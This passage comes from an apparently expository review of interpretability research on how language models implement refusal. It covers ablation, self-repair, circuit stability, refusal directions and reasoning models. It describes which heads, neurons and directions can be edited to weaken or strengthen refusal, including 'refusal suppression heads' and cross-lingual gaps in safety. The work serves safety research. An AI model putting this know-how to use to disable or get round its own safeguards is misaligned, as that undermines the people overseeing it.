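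But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical variation of 0.12. The model needed the neurons to be active, but they seemed to carry no information about the particular capital, which made them permissive in Quintana and colleagues' sense. Identifying a permissive role in mice took three stages of silencing over many days, whereas in a language model it takes only a second kind of ablation.

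The choice of ablation method matters less in some experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation of whole circuits and found that the resulting drops in accuracy were highly correlated. For circuits found with one common technique, the average score for how much a task depended on its circuit was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. A whole circuit may contain enough informative components for both ablation methods to do similar damage, but the same may not be true of a group of 12 neurons or a single head.

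### How many components must go

Tests of larger groups show that ablating a single component often misses an effect that several components share, and that the degree of sharing differs between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that make models with image input favour prior knowledge over what a picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, disabling 21 such heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, disabling any one head alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

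These heads may share the work rather than act as backups. Together they may contribute more than the task requires, as when six people carry a table that four could lift. Disabling one still lowered the model's preference for its answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the others did not fully make up for it. Researchers can't distinguish shared work from a backup by counting only changed answers, but they can start to by measuring how close the model came to changing its answer.

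Sharing may also increase with model size and training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tested the ability to copy text at four model sizes. In the smaller or less trained models, removing one or two heads destroyed this ability. In the larger, fully trained models, it took removing three, and no single head stood out. Frank likewise found that the strongest single head had less effect in larger models. The increase from two heads to three matters because testing every group of three is far less practical than testing every pair.

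In some small groups of neurons, many different combinations can preserve the model's predictions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 subsets of six neurons involved in predictions about "an" and vowels. Removing all six produced a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.56 from the model's original predictions. Keeping only the strongest neuron reduced this to 0.68, and adding a second reduced it to 0.07, about as low as keeping all six. Several of the other neurons could serve as the second one, though the amount of overlap between neurons varied across groups.

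Yavuz's second study found that different sets of neurons can often change the same answer. Three small models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only the first step, which in this example is who the main character is. In most cases the model then preferred the answer to the first step ("Simba") to the answer to the full question ("Scar"). Changing a few of the 12 was usually enough. Among the questions where changing all 12 worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

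If changing either of two separate sets of neurons is enough to overturn an answer, neither set protects the answer when the other changes, which is closer to the opposite of redundancy. The neurons someone found may therefore not be the only ones through which the answer can be changed. For refusal, this would mean that protecting one such set leaves the others exposed. Separate sets were common when the model had only a slight preference for its answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, and the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the pattern needs confirmation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar finding for whole circuits, which can differ in structure but be interchangeable in function, and links it to degeneracy in biology.

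### Substitutes in refusal

The experiments on self-repair used names, facts and ordinary text rather than refusals, so they don't establish how often a refusal head has a substitute. But they do help us interpret some earlier results. In Phi-4-mini, for example, disabling Frank's gate alone barely reduced refusals, while disabling it along with nine other heads stopped most of them. The other heads may have compensated for the gate, or the ten together may have contributed more than refusal requires, so nine were enough. Scoring the nine heads before and after removing the gate would help distinguish these explanations, because their effects should grow if they compensate for the gate and stay the same if they contribute independently.

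Siu and colleagues give a more direct hint. The blocks outside their chosen set seemed to carry part of the refusal signal in Qwen and Mistral but very little in Gemma and Phi. Whether other components can replace a located one may therefore depend on the model.

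## Whether the same components do the work on other inputs

The third premise is that the same components do the same job on other inputs. A researcher who has found the components behind a refusal, along with any substitutes, has still studied only a limited set of prompts. Most of the evidence comes from grammar, arithmetic and copying tasks, for which researchers can generate thousands of prompts with known answers. Experiments on refusal test the premise less directly because they mostly compare directions in the residual stream rather than individual components.

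### Consistency and specificity

Circuit studies usually check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani also measured consistency, which is how far the same components recur across individual inputs of one task, and specificity, which is how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others. The third premise concerns consistency. Specificity matters to anyone who wants to change one behaviour without damaging the rest of the model.

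They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task and school science questions, and five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all the components and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S_P$, contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

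$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 30 components and 24 of them are in the task's circuit, that example contributes 0.8.

To measure specificity, they zeroed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

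$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that losing another task's circuit does as much harm as losing the task's own. The results depended heavily on the size of the unit. These are the figures for the main scoring method, with $P$ set at 50%:

| Unit | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
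| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, and neurons were specific but not consistent.

Reuse of 3.9% is low, but higher than chance would produce. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. On most tasks, zeroing the few neurons that recur did far more damage than zeroing the same number of random neurons, although on the John and Mary task it did no damage.

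The 88.6%, however, is weaker evidence than it looks, at least in some models. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% of its components is about 23 units. The task circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. If a method always ranks MLP blocks highest, each example's circuit will contain nearly all of them, so any two examples will appear to use the same components, whatever the model does inside those blocks.

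The lack of specificity has a similar cause. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Every task probably needs these components, much as every video game needed certain transistors in the processor Jonas and Kording studied. Two tasks can also use different neurons in the same block, so the model may still perform them in different ways. Addition was an exception, since removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

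Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that features correspond to single concepts better than neurons do. The features were about as specific as neurons but only slightly more consistent.

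Researchers who identify safety-relevant heads or blocks therefore have some reason to expect the same ones to be relevant on other prompts. They also have to check that these components don't support everything else the model does, which Zhou and colleagues did in part by testing reading and reasoning.

### When two searches disagree

Li and Subramani ran their comparisons with two scoring methods. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts' activations, so it is less likely than a single gradient to miss a saturated attention head. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant as it passes back through the layers.

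To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If the circuits are the same size, they shared about 37% and 72% of their components, respectively. The choice of method thus affected the list of components more than the choice of task did. The contrast between large units and neurons appeared with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any one list.

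Even a single method can return different circuits for what is nominally the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks in GPT-2 and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They compared the connections that it selected:

| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
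|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling old prompts causes more variation than writing new ones. This may be because resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so each circuit is based on fewer distinct prompts. The paraphrase figures also leave out one of the three tasks.

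The last column suggests that some of this instability comes from failed searches. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the circuits for the John and Mary task had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the whole model on at least 69% of prompts. When two circuits fail to reproduce a behaviour, the differences between them are poor evidence about how the model produces it. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2. If the trend continues, circuits will be even less stable in the far larger models that most safety work is about.

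### Different circuits with the same function

A search can find different circuits even when the model's mechanism is the same. Suppose either of two connections, A or B, is enough for a behaviour, and the search deletes every connection whose loss barely affects the output. If it tests A first, it deletes A, because B still works, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A. The two circuits have no connections in common, although the model is the same.

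*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an experiment that separates structural differences from functional ones. The model reads a series of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the next word. Makou and colleagues kept this copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran three circuit searches per condition (four frequency bands and a mixed control) in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

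Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. The difference was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structures could have concluded that the models use one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the original band and by 0.733 elsewhere. Across the five models, the gain elsewhere was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band, so the apparently specialized connections helped with nearly all words.

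The added connections were also replaceable. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict common core lacked, without the band-specific connections. One would expect this if the model has several routes and each search keeps a somewhat different selection.

Repeated searches on the same band support the same conclusion. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections turned up in all three searches. Yet across the models, a circuit from one search was on average about as accurate on another search's test prompts as on its own. Makou and colleagues also copied activations from runs on words of one frequency into runs on words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, so these models seem to represent rare and common words in the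 same way where the activations were copied.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that each rule relied on different components. They then applied their procedure and found both structural and functional differences.

However, the circuits in the main experiment were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contained more connections. A second task, matching verbs to their subjects, supports their explanation. The rare-word circuits in that task were not systematically larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred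 better.

If refusal works like this, two teams that study different harmful requests could list different components for the same mechanism. Testing each list on the other team's requests would show whether this had happened. Removing a behaviour is harder, because a single search can miss other components that produce it just as well, and removing only the listed ones may leave the behaviour in place.

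### New prompt formats

Changing the structure of a prompt is a harder test than changing its vocabulary. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to GPT-2's circuit for the John and Mary sentences. According to the original account, the circuit finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. The new prompts repeated both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away. This procedure should then fail, but GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time.

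The circuits found on the new prompts contained all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections. The only additions were 10 connections when Mary's name occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times, so the original connections made up 92% and 85% of the totals. This is some of the best evidence for a stable set of components, although it concerns one task in one small model.

The same experiment shows how an isolated circuit can mislead. On the new prompts, though not on the original ones, the original circuit tested alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did:

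| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary's name once | 3.48 logits | 3.12 logits |
| Mary's name twice | 2.12 logits | 2.72 logits |
| Mary's name three times | 1.23 logits | 3.17 logits |

To isolate a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. Here the replacement blocked the paths from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates. Those heads received only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" and answered correctly. The full model has to handle both repetitions. Nainani and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve the task this way, and that the circuit succeeded because of how they tested it. Similarly, checking only whether an isolated safety circuit still refuses new requests could mislead researchers about how the full model handles them.

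A head can also perform the same function across prompts while relying on different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head, they identified the signals from earlier components that caused it to attend to a particular token, then traced those signals further back. In GPT-2, the circuits for the John and Mary prompts formed two clusters, based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, based on the wording of the sentence.

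One of GPT-2's name-copying heads was active in both clusters but received very different signals. When the correct name came second in the opening pair, as "Kelly" does in "Jack and Kelly", earlier heads marked it as the second item. When the correct name came first, that cue didn't help, and the head relied on more general signs of repetition and parallel structure.

A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. They also did not test whether a circuit from one cluster would work on the other cluster's prompts. It might, since the word-frequency experiment found reliable structural differences that made almost no difference to function. Still, the difference between the signals fits the task, because a cue for "second item" can help only when the answer is the second item.

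A multilingual model used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some signals were specific to one language. Closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

A refusal head could likewise respond to a threat because of the vocabulary in one request and the grammar in another. It would be on the list for both requests, but removing the violent vocabulary would change its response only to the first.

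Differences in components sometimes accompany differences in behaviour. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits (one to eight) in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, Sun ranked every connection in Gemma-2-2B by how much it mattered, then correlated the rankings across subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, with sums that had a longer first number in a different family from sums that had a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks formed a single group, which suggests that some components matter for addition in general.

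In some cases, accuracy on addition differed by more than 20% depending on whether the longer number came first. Order should make no difference to a model that has learned to add, and Sun takes this as a sign that the model lacks one general method. The evidence is a correlation, but it offers a practical check for refusal. If a model refuses one kind of request less reliably than another, a difference between the circuits for the two kinds is more likely to be real.

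### Refusals of different kinds

Models refuse for many reasons, so the components involved could vary more for refusal than for addition. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones per kind.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A few pairs were close to perpendicular.

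These similarities suggest that the directions have something in common, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. But part of the similarity may come from the method. For most of the 11 kinds, the researchers subtracted the average of the same harmless prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts would shift all the resulting directions the same way.

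A second line of evidence comes from Joad and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of shared features, including features for harmful requests and prohibited content. Some features outside the core were associated with a particular style of reply, such as a legal disclaimer or a short statement that the model doesn't understand.

Steering along almost any of the directions made the models refuse most requests, but erasing one of them usually stopped only a small share of the refusals in a mixed set. A direction computed from all 11 kinds of request together had a much broader effect. A direction computed from one kind of request can therefore be sufficient for refusal in general without being necessary for it. This is acceptable when the goal is to strengthen refusal, but showing that refusal *depends* on a direction requires evidence from many kinds of request.

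These 11 sets of requests differ in topic and wording as well as in the reason for refusing, so the directions may partly reflect what the requests are about. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of an invented person. Another makes a similar request about a real but sensitive target. The other two are close rewrites that the model should answer. The researchers tested three instruction-trained models and three versions they trained further to refuse for both reasons. They kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results apply to clear cases.

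Subtracting the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its counterpart gave one direction for missing knowledge and one for safety. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. This is higher than the typical figure in the comparison of 11 kinds, which suggests that differences in topic had hidden some of the common signal. The comparison is rough because Son and colleagues report the best layer for each model.

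They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the midpoint between the two, which sounds like stronger evidence but isn't. For two directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the projection onto the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}}$$

so it follows from the cosine similarity alone. Two perpendicular directions would still have a projection of 0.71.

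Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from answerable prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, about the same as its accuracy on safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was 95% to 96% accurate on its own kind but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The second probe may have learned to detect invented names or some other peculiarity of unanswerable questions. So a probe may not use a signal that two kinds of refusal share, and high accuracy on one kind is weak evidence of high accuracy on the other.

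Son and colleagues propose that a common signal first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason. In their data, the two kinds of refusal diverge sharply in the final layers. The common direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Disabling the ten heads that contributed most to the late signal for knowledge refusals weakened that signal more than disabling random heads did. However, the asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal exists well before the layers proposed to add it. This makes the proposed order of events less certain.

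Neither study establishes whether the same heads and blocks write the common signal for every kind of refusal. The closest evidence comes from the component studies, in which Zhou and colleagues found the same few important heads on two datasets, and Siu and colleagues' set of blocks kept its effect on 512 new prompts. These results suggest a stable core of components, but they cover mostly straightforward harmful requests, not the adversarial prompts under which some safety heads become inactive.

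### The size of the unit

The evidence for a stable core comes mainly from large units, such as heads and MLP blocks, and from averaged directions. The evidence for variation comes mainly from neurons, individual connections and the signals that heads receive. This difference is partly due to the size of the units studied. If 50 neurons in an MLP block respond to threats and a different 50 respond to fraud, a study of blocks would find that both kinds of request use the same block, while a study of neurons would find no overlap.

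In the copying experiment, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only about 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest Pythia model. When Makou and colleagues kept *every* outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. Many circuit studies use this more generous test. It makes the common core look almost complete, although most of the connections the core needs were not among those shared by all five conditions.

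A safety engineer can target heads and blocks, which tend to recur from one prompt to the next, but removing them can damage unrelated abilities. Neurons are smaller and more closely tied to one task, but a list of them compiled from one set of prompts will miss many that matter for the next. Statistical work on larger samples won't remove this trade-off if the model uses different neurons each time.

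Using directions instead of components may avoid this problem, because different components can write the same direction on different inputs. Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to safety measures that act on directions. The refusal studies give this idea some support, as long as the direction comes from a varied set of requests. On present evidence, the third premise is therefore more plausible for a common refusal signal than for a fixed list of the components that produce it. Both studies that compared kinds of refusal measured that signal at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

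## Whether the same components do the work at other tokens

The fourth premise is that the same components do the same job at every token of a reply. Most of the experiments described so far, including the Ships scores, can't test this because they stop at the first token.

A head that helps start the refusal to write the threatening letter may still have the same role fifty tokens later. It may instead have a different role, such as copying the neighbour's name, or it may be inactive while another head carries the information about the threat. The premise holds only in the first case. If the head changes roles, altering it to strengthen refusals could disturb something unrelated later in the text. If another head takes over, an engineer who protects only the first head leaves the second unprotected.

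### Scores added up over positions

Automatic circuit searches usually score each connection between components by adding up its scores at every position in the prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that this can mislead in two ways. A connection that scores 100 at one token and −95 at another would total 5, so the search would discard it even though it matters a great deal at both tokens. A connection that scores 4 at each of 30 tokens would total 120 and outrank one that scores 100 at a single decisive token.

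To measure the effect of each distortion, they ranked GPT-2's connections for the John and Mary task with and without it. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. For the second distortion, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their own method scores every connection separately at each position, including those through which a head at one token reads from earlier tokens. They tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the older kind but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

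Scoring by position is harder when prompts differ in length, because the seventh token of one prompt may play a different role from the seventh token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into spans by role, so that "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of the sentence. Spans chosen by a language model give results about as good as spans designed by people. Studies of refusal also need to match tokens by role, even among the formatting tokens after a request. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the token three back from the end is of a different kind in Llama than in Gemma, because their chat formats differ.

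These circuits cover positions within a prompt and a single answer. They show that a component's importance depends on position, but not what happens to that importance as a reply gets longer.

### Heads that take turns

The clearest evidence that different heads perform the same function at different steps of generation comes from copying rather than refusal. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence in a long document and asked models to repeat it. They counted a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model produced next. Earlier researchers had averaged such scores over many texts and treated the highest-scoring heads as a model's fixed set of retrieval heads.

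In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were retrieving at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. The sets at neighbouring steps had an average Jaccard index of 0.28, which means about six heads in common for two sets of 13. In four other models, the index ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

Disabling the heads that were active at each step hurt performance far more than disabling a similar number chosen from the fixed list or at random. When the active heads were disabled, other heads started retrieving, including several from the fixed list. This self-repair compensated far too little for the loss, and accuracy dropped from 100% to zero with 20 active heads disabled.

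Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads are not drawn from a somewhat larger fixed pool, since the overlap falls to 0.12 when they compare the active heads with the top 100 heads on the fixed list instead of the top 20. This doesn't follow, because the Jaccard index has to be low when one set is much larger than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the index would be only 13/100 = 0.13. An index of 0.12 implies that about 12 of the 13 are in the top 100, which is what we would expect if they were drawn from a larger fixed pool.

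So a longer list, about a tenth of the model's heads, would cover most of the retrieval at most steps, although most of those heads would be inactive at any one time. The changes are also fairly predictable. A small network could identify which heads were retrieving from the model's final hidden state, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 (F1 combines missed heads and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

The components responsible for refusal may change less from token to token than those responsible for retrieval. To copy a sentence, the model has to find a new word at every step, whereas a refusal could depend on one decision that guides the rest of the reply.

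### Refusal signals in the middle of a prompt

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which positions in a request affect refusal. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied the residual stream from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request. They counted only full refusals, which excluded cases where the model began with "I'm" but continued with "happy" rather than "sorry".

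Copying the states at "How to make a" had no effect because the two runs are identical up to that point. Copying the state at "bomb" had an effect even in early layers, since that state contains the word itself. The strongest effect came at the next token, the question mark, and only in the middle layers. By then the model must have computed something from the harmful word. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

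Averaging over 40 pairs of prompts, lined up on the harmful word, showed the same pattern, with the effect moving to deeper layers at later tokens. Each head belongs to one layer, so different heads may carry the signal as the prompt continues. But Hu and colleagues patched the whole state of the residual stream and did not score individual heads.

The last token still matters despite the weaker effect there, because the model has to produce its reply from that position. A patch at the question mark can influence every later position, whereas a patch at the last token has to compete with "cake", which the later layers can still read from earlier in the prompt. This may explain some of the difference in strength. The experiment does show that scoring components only at the last token can miss a strong cause of refusal earlier in the prompt.

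Refusal can also depend on several positions at once. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two possible answers and told them either to answer or to refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the last position's state from the refusing run into the answering run never produced an explicit refusal, but copying the last three positions produced one in 84% of cases. When the model was told to give the wrong answer instead of refusing, copying one position was enough. These models refused because a prompt told them to, so the result may not carry over fully to refusals learned in safety training, although Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with harmful requests.

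*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a similar result outside refusal, for models that had to infer a task from worked examples in the prompt. A probe at one position was 100% accurate, yet replacing the state there never switched the model to another task at any of 28 layers. Replacing the states at all the example answers together switched the task in 96% of cases for pairs of tasks with compatible formats, though the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%. When several positions hold copies of the same information, any one copy can be enough, so testing positions one at a time can miss all of them.

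### Early detection and late writing

If a model recognizes harm while reading the request, other components may still have to turn that recognition into a refusal many tokens later. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Of its 19 layers, 18 each have 128 smaller MLP blocks, called experts, instead of the usual one. The model sends each token to six of them, so the components at work can change from one token to the next.

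Sarvam-30B sometimes complies in an Indian language with a request it refuses in English. To test whether it fails to detect the harm, Kompella and Mahajan computed a harm direction for each of six languages from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language ones, and about 0.95 among the Indian-language ones. The model evidently detects harm in much the same way in all six languages.

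The model writes the refusal along a different direction from the one that represents harm. Its states when it refuses and when it complies differ most in the last layers, and this difference is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (a cosine of at most 0.10). The experts used for different languages also overlap less in the last layer. The Jaccard index between the ten experts most associated with harm in English and those for the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 but 0.03, no better than chance, at layer 18, the last layer.

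Kompella and Mahajan then pushed the model along the harm direction at layer 10 and estimated, at successive depths, how likely it was to produce a refusal word:

| Layer | Change in the refusal word's log-probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

Within a single pass, the push died out before reaching the output. But repeating it at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random push of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. In a separate comparison of layers, the rate for layer 10 was 80%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Compared with layer 10, the push worked about as well or better at layers 5 and 8, and much less well from layer 12 onwards.

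They conclude that the refusal develops over the course of generation. This is plausible because changing the activations at one token can affect later tokens in two ways. Later positions can attend to the altered activations, and any text the change leads the model to write, such as a sentence expressing doubt, becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because the single-pass test measured the log-probability of the refusal word at one token, while the repeated push was judged by whole replies. That log-probability was about −38, a probability below one in $10^{16}$, so the model was very unlikely to refuse at that token with or without the push. Pushing only at the first few tokens and then counting refusals would show how much the repetition adds. Kompella and Mahajan also tested the effect over generation in only one model,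 Sarvam-30B.

Two attribution methods both found that, in that model's last layer, the experts promote refusal and the attention block suppresses it. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. Editing or removing only the heads that attribution identified as suppressing refusal had no effect, although many replies in those tests reached the length limit before the model gave an answer.

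### Refusals that form during reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have more opportunity to settle on a refusal late. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four such models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, the models generated five chains of reasoning and five answers from each chain. A separate evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores varied less within a chain than between chains, so the reasoning influences whether a model refuses.

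To find where in the reasoning this happens, the researchers selected prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome became settled more gradually.

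On a broader set of prompts, reasoning made much less difference. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether each of four models would refuse. The probes had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply, and guessing gives 0.5. The first word alone predicted the outcome little better than guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Turning reasoning on or off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

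Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the reasoning appeared to shift, for example from leaning towards refusal to favouring compliance. In about 74% of these cases, the final outcome was already almost fixed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the turning point only on prompts where the outcome varied, 32 for each model they analysed. Most requests are probably clear enough for the model to settle on an outcome early, while a few are so borderline that a slight change in wording changes the outcome.

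Early decisions make it harder to tell which of the three possibilities holds for a refusal head. If the first sentence of the reasoning already leans towards refusal, that sentence itself leads the model to continue towards refusal. The head that helped produce it may have no further effect, and the later tokens may depend on ordinary heads that keep any text consistent with its beginning. Counting those as "safety heads" would then be misleading, even though the refusal depends on them.

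### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that some reasoning models seem set to refuse until the end of their reasoning and then comply. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary replies and applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the probe's average refusal score on harmful prompts rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are mostly formatting tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

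To explain this "refusal cliff", Yin and colleagues took each head's output at the tokens where the score fell and put it through the same probe. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score, and the researchers called these refusal suppression heads. When they disabled the strongest 3%, the models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Before that, the two models for which they give a full comparison had answered about 31% and 32% on one standard test.

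That change in behaviour is good evidence that these heads work against refusal. But Yin and colleagues scored them only at the cliff. Earlier in the reasoning, the heads might also suppress refusal but be outweighed, or they might do something else or be inactive. The scores also measure only each head's direct contribution, and Yin and colleagues cite self-repair as a limit on what ablation can achieve.

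Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at a different point, the first generated token. They derived refusal directions from the safety heads of ordinary chat models and measured how strongly related reasoning models expressed them on harmful prompts. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read the prompt, but at that first token it stayed strong in the chat models and collapsed in the reasoning models.

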